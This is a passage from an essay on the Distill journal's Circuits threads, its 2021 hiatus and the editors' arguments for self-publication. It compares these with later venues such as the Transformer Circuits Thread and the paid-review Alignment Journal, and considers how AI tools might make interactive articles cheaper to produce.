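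It is much less clear that threads got results out faster. *Zoom In* reported in March 2020 that the team had rebuilt the network's curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, but the full account, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), came out ten months later. The self-organising systems articles appeared about six months apart. A thread let researchers announce a result early and explain it later, but a blog or a preprint would have done that too.

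Both threads promised critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and this commentary was the biggest disappointment. The clearest example in the Circuits thread follows *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021). The article shows that when a network splits a layer into parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin, neurons with related functions tend to gather in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch that holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. *Branch Specialization* puts the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰.

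Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, compared this with the brain, where one visual pathway identifies objects and another locates them. They wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each brain area to need its own developmental instructions, but that the networks specialised without any. They suggested damaging parts of an artificial network to imitate the loss of particular neurons in Alzheimer's disease. Their comment is interesting and appreciative, but they ran no experiments and disputed none of the findings. Nolan had also read a first draft, so he already knew the work.

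Five other Circuits articles, including *Zoom In* and *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, carry no outside comment, although there were sceptics. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 computer vision conference, Olah listed several papers whose authors doubted that individual neurons have clear meanings. One was by Ilyas and colleagues, who had already been through a Distill discussion and would have been obvious people to invite to comment.

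The team did get criticism in private. *Zoom In* thanks the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for criticizing them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, a standard way to measure how a neuron's response changes with the stimulus. They adopted the method and used it in later articles. *Curve Circuits* thanks ten people for detailed feedback, including Fred Hohman. This feedback probably improved the articles, but readers can't see the objections or judge whether the authors answered them.

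Who organised the commentary probably explains much of the difference from the discussion article. In 2019 an editor recruited critics, and the publication consisted entirely of their comments and the replies. In a thread, commentary was an optional addition to someone else's article, and the thread's organisers had their own research to finish.

Many more people joined the Circuits chat channel than wrote for the thread. Olah reported in his slides that the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and that about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. There were also several unpublished drafts. In January 2021 *Curve Circuits* put the number of people at more than 600, though this may count everyone on Distill's Slack. *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues) lists nine authors, seven of them at OpenAI. The other two, Ben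 Egan of Mount Royal University and Swee Kiat Lim of Stanford, also co-authored *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), where their credited contribution was a code notebook. *Zoom In* had anticipated articles by Stefan Sietzen, an outside member of the channel, but Sietzen is not among the thread's authors.

It isn't clear why the drafts never appeared. The rule that previous authors chose new articles may have discouraged outsiders, since until February 2021 all of those authors worked at OpenAI. But nothing suggests that they turned anyone away, and the work needed to finish a Distill article is at least as likely to be the reason.

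The self-organising systems thread mixed fields somewhat better, because Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, co-wrote its opening article with three Google researchers. But Levin was involved before the thread existed, so the format didn't bring him in. Sam Greydanus, who had written for Distill before, joined the author list later.

Outsiders did take up the Circuits research. Gorton (2024), at Cellware Labs, went back to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for separating the features that a network mixes together. Gorton found that at least some of the neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret contribute to features that people can understand. The thread had invited this kind of follow-up, but it came three years after the thread's last article and in a separate paper.

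Distill appears never to have published its promised re-evaluation of threads. The hiatus essay would have been the natural place for it, since both trials were well under way by July 2021. In that essay, Distill mentioned the self-organising systems work with pride and allowed existing threads to continue, but did not say whether the format had succeeded. The editors may still have thought threads worthwhile, or may not have wanted to cut off work in progress. Anthropic, the AI company where Olah later worked, kept the name and the general idea for its Transformer Circuits Thread.

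## The editors' 2021 verdict and the later argument over journals and self-publication

On 2 July 2021 Distill's editors stopped taking submissions for a year and said they might extend the break indefinitely. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the essay explaining why. The editors were exhausted, but they also argued that a journal had been the wrong structure for their goals and that most authors would do better to self-publish.

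### Academic credit and the supply of articles

Distill's founders had hoped that a real journal would persuade institutions to take unusual work seriously. After four years, the editors no longer believed this. They thought open-minded institutions valued a good article wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even if a journal had published it.

This is the least supported claim in the essay. The editors gave no examples of hiring or promotion decisions, and they may not have seen many. Most of the journal's early authors worked at Google and did not need tenure. A junior academic in a conservative department had the most to gain from the journal label, but might have written a conference paper instead because of the work involved in a Distill article.

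In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale (2025) puts more of the blame on how academia measures research. Citation metrics were designed for conventional papers, and search engines like Google Scholar tend to favour PDFs in scholarly journals. If that's right, giving an interactive article a DOI solves only a small part of the problem.

The editors also concluded that the main bottleneck was the effort an article took and the rare mix of scientific and design skill it needed. Less than a year earlier, Hohman and colleagues had called for more outlets, writing in Distill itself. Later events mostly support the editors' conclusion. They had worried that Distill "occupies institutional space" and might be discouraging someone who could run such a journal better. But almost four years after they stepped aside, Oderinwale still noted the absence of a successor.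 If Distill had been discouraging others, somebody would probably have replaced it by then.

The two diagnoses overlap, however, because an outlet can reduce an author's effort if it provides editing, programming and money, as The Parametric Press did. Distill provided a lot of editing, but the editors did it for free and couldn't keep it up.

### Editors as mentors, judges and authors

The editors called feedback and mentorship Distill's largest function, and thought a journal was a poor way to provide them. A good mentor takes on a few people with similar interests and starts early, while an editor has to deal with whoever submits, often too late to give the most useful advice because the foundations of the article are already settled. The editor then has to reject some of the people they have been helping.

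Sometimes an editor did so much work on an article that the author offered co-authorship. Distill's editors thought this would be a healthy reward for tens of hours of work. But an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. Even if a colleague took over the decision, the journal would be publishing another article by one of its editors, which people already criticised it for doing.

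The editors are the only source for all of this, but they were describing their own work, and they had complained about the same conflict in 2018, when they removed mentorship from the review process. Still, most journals avoid the problem by not mentoring anyone, and universities often have one academic supervise a doctoral thesis and others examine it. Distill was probably too small to divide the work this way. The conflict is a serious problem for a tiny journal that helps rebuild its submissions, but it isn't much of an argument against journals in general.

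Few people had both the skill and the desire to make this kind of article, so many of those who did were already editors or later became editors. Critics saw the editors' articles in Distill as self-promotion, and the editors held back several that they thought readers would value. They suspected that happy readers outnumbered the critics but stayed silent.

The editors may have been right about the readers, but a reader who enjoys an editor's article still can't tell whether the journal would have accepted an equally good one from a stranger. Kent Anderson had made this suspicion of favoritism concrete in 2018 by counting the bylines. It doesn't arise on a personal website, where nobody claims that an independent editor approved the article. Self-publication was therefore clearly the better choice for the editors' own work.

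Distill's editors blamed their burnout on these conflicting goals and on standards they couldn't meet. They had tried to bring early submissions up to the quality they wanted, which could take as much work as writing a short article. They never decided how much help they owed an author, so they always felt they were falling short.

There is no reason to doubt that the editors burned out, but their explanation is more of a guess, based on the fact that several of them did. They were also doing a demanding second job without pay, which might have exhausted them even at a journal with consistent goals.

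### Would money or lower standards have saved it?

Some later commenters thought that a journal like Distill could work with at least two full-time editors. In their view, delegating to junior staff wouldn't have helped much at first, because training people to share the editors' taste takes longer than doing the work yourself. Others thought Distill's standards were too high, and that a normal machine learning paper with some runnable code and a few rough interactive diagrams could improve on a PDF even if its writing was mediocre.

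Salaries would have dealt with the unpaid overtime and perhaps the slow reviews, but they would not have made it easier to reject someone after weeks of helping them, or removed the suspicion about editors' bylines. It would also have been hard to hire people who were good at both research and design and wanted to spend their days on other people's articles.

Lower standards would have directly reduced the hours spent on each article, but would have served readers somewhat less well. Most readers had already ignored the slider in the article on dimensionality reduction, and even more would probably have ignored rougher diagrams. Articles would still have offered runnable code, but authors can already share a notebook without a special journal.

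The editors had considered handing Distill to someone else but decided against it because they valued its "weird and idiosyncratic vision" and preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than dilute it with weaker editing. Their decision was about what Distill should be, so we can infer little from it about whether a plainer or better-funded journal would have survived.

### The case for self-publication

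Distill's editors expected most research to end up self-published, either on websites made for single articles or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv". They pointed out that many physicists already publish mainly on the preprint server arXiv, where a lot of machine learning research also appears. They thought a few kinds of work would still need something like a journal.

A journal gives collaborating institutions a neutral place to publish. If their article appears on one institution's blog, readers may assume that the work is mostly that institution's. ArXiv normally solves this problem for papers, but the editors noted that it supported only PDFs. As an alternative, they suggested giving each article its own website, as David Ha and collaborators had done for their work on "world models" using Distill's template and GitHub's web hosting.

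Self-publication is also fast, and authors don't have to fit a journal's scope or format. The editors thought it also improved incentives. In ordinary review, authors have the most at stake but little control, while overworked reviewers and editors have no particular reason to hurry. When authors ask colleagues for comments before publishing, they can organise the process quickly, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept the paper.

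The editors granted that journal-led peer review has benefits. It can stop misinformation and results that nobody can reproduce, save readers from papers that aren't worth their time, and give junior researchers feedback they can't get elsewhere. It can also make competing groups answer each other's criticism, and double-blind review, where authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, may be fairer.

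The editors doubted whether these benefits justified reviewing everything. The public has a strong interest in catching errors in a paper about COVID, but for each such paper, thousands of others are read only by a handful of researchers, often the same people who would review them. The editors wanted reviewers to concentrate on important and controversial work. In their experience with discussion articles, reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when they thought a review mattered to the community and would count as a scientific contribution.

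That experience seems to consist of the one discussion article in 2019, and few other papers would attract so much effort. The discussion also needed an editor to organise it. It is a good argument for replacing routine, hidden reviews with visible ones, but an editor would still have to choose the papers and find the reviewers.

### Who reviews self-published work?

In a separate debate about research on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), Adam Shimi argued in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* that it was hard to get deep feedback on work self-published only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Shimi added that conference reviewers might be thorough but were unlikely to consider what a paper meant for alignment, and that some papers didn't suit conferences.

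Several commenters disagreed. One said that a journal's main purpose is to certify quality, which it can do only if it has prestige. Another had heard safety researchers say that the papers in an existing journal for research on artificial general intelligence were probably not worth reading. A third doubted that a specialist journal would give better reviews than forum discussions and informal comments, but suggested that anyone who started one make it an "overlay journal", which reviews papers that stay on a preprint server.

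Shimi replied that the only expert review of this kind of work took place in comments on private Google documents. Shimi mostly accepted that a journal's reviews would be no better than those comments, and perhaps slightly worse. But an author needs the right contacts to get such comments, and readers never see them. Distill's editors had praised this kind of informal review, which works best for well-connected people like them.

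Opening the comments to everyone doesn't solve the problem either. Oderinwale notes that alphaXiv lets readers comment on any arXiv paper, yet most papers there have no comments. Oderinwale adds that researchers may fear for their reputations if they criticise peers in public.

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a well-connected team can publish research and get outside comments on it without a journal. The thread is a website, started in December 2021, less than six months after Distill's hiatus began, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish long articles in a style close to Distill's. No outside editor decides what appears. Its 2022 article "Toy Models of Superposition" ends with signed comments from researchers outside the company, some of whom had replicated its results. The paper credits Distill's discussion article and the original Circuits thread as the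 inspiration for inviting these comments.

That is more public criticism than most of the original thread's articles received. But the authors chose the critics and could have published without them. The website also belongs to one company, so it isn't the neutral venue that the hiatus essay described. An unknown researcher could copy the template in an afternoon, but would struggle to get replies from experts at other laboratories.

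Distill's editors recommended only one outlet by name: VISxAI, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI that runs alongside the IEEE VIS conference. It accepts interactive articles and gives authors outside reviewers and an audience. But a workshop is a weaker credential than a journal, so it does little for an author whose department already distrusts the format.

Software may soon do part of a reviewer's work. According to the managing editors of the new Alignment Journal, the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI-written review, for less than a dollar per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially for finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of respondents said that one had changed their evaluation. A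 self-publishing author can now get a cheap check for mistakes, but readers who don't know the author still need another way to tell whether the paper is worth their time.

### A new journal that left out interactive diagrams

The Alignment Journal is a direct test of Shimi's side of the argument. When its founders announced it in 2026, they described reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and unpaid review as a flawed model. They also admitted that the project could fail and waste researchers' time.

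In April 2026, the Alignment Journal proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished in two weeks, would earn $1,200. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, and argued that this was reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

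One reviewer can earn another $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract", published with the accepted paper, on what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. The founders had tried this with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. In one example, the reviewer Rif Saurous explains a model of how AI systems acquire general abilities, then warns that the paper is heavy on algebra and doesn't explain why those abilities appear so suddenly.

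Reviewer abstracts give readers some of what Distill's discussion article gave them, in a few paragraphs and for every accepted paper. They are also milder, since an author who can't accept the wording can withdraw the paper, and the reviewer isn't expected to rerun anything. They caused very little conflict in the ODYSSEY trial. Reviewers in the trial sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors afterwards, so the founders considered tying pay to the whole conversation.

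The Alignment Journal also requires authors to post a preprint, with a few exceptions, and forbids them to publish the same work in another journal or conference. Distill had been wary of work that had already appeared informally, but the new journal treats self-publication as the normal first step and reviews the work afterwards, much as an overlay journal does.

The Alignment Journal planned to publish articles mainly as web pages, with PDFs available, but warned that it might launch with PDFs alone because conversion was "thorny and somewhat burdensome". It ruled out interactive content for now because "we do not think the large effort is worth the modest benefit". Its founders gave no figures for the effort or the benefit, but they had read Distill's account of its own end, called it "well taken" and promised a later post on its lessons.

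The journal opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*, the fifth post in a series about the project. Going by the posts' descriptions, none of the five is devoted to Distill's lessons, although the fifth surveys earlier projects. At the opening, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review. Those papers together had three of the nine reviewers they needed, so it is much too early to say whether the payments work.

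The journal also won't show whether paid editors could have saved Distill, because it pays reviewers but, according to the April plans, not editors. Its eight senior editors have not promised to redesign authors' diagrams, and they can recruit other researchers to handle individual papers. They also have support that Distill lacked, including an operations head, a software lead and a year of philanthropic funding.

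The Alignment Journal doesn't replace Distill's content either. It will consider insightful synthesis, which leaves some room for exposition. But it normally declines, without review, interpretability papers that report findings about a model and make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. It would probably have declined Distill's article on high-low frequency detectors for that reason.

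### Making interactive articles cheaper

If effort was the bottleneck, making the articles easier to produce might be a better remedy than a new journal. Oderinwale proposes that authors share and reuse explanatory components instead of building each one from scratch. For example, a biologist who uses t-SNE, a dimensionality reduction method, could cite an interactive diagram from Distill's 2016 article on the method and embed it in a new paper, so that readers could see how the method's settings change the resulting plot. The technology exists, since one web page can display part of another, and arXiv has begun to offer papers in HTML.

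The proposal would suit standard methods that hundreds of papers use, but it would work less well for new ideas because a diagram built for one argument often has the wrong examples or notation for another. Goh's momentum diagrams, for instance, make most sense after the reader has followed the mathematics around them. An embedded diagram would also stop working in every paper that used it if the original page broke. Oderinwale acknowledges that somebody must first build a good starting collection, which takes the same rare skills and many of the same hours. Distill had already made its template and its articles' code public, but few others copied its methods.

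AI coding tools could make a bigger difference. According to Oderinwale, each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer, and an AI model can now do much of the developer's work. But there is only indirect evidence that this has made interactive articles easy to produce. In April 2026 the Alignment Journal's founders said that language models had made converting papers between formats much easier than a year or two before, but "still not costless". Authors wanted very high accuracy, and the models remained unreliable on some aspects of appearance. Turning a finished paper into a web page is also simpler than inventing a diagram that explains it.

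The founders knew these tools well and still decided that interactive content wasn't worth the effort. Their decision is some evidence for that view, although they were in a hurry to launch, publish mostly theoretical work, and estimated the effort rather than measuring it.

How much time AI can save depends on which tasks took the time. Distill's editors mostly helped authors with design and writing. Faster coding speeds up that work only indirectly, by letting an author try five versions of a diagram in the time it once took to build one. The author still has to notice which version would mislead a newcomer, and may need to watch a few newcomers use the diagrams to find out.
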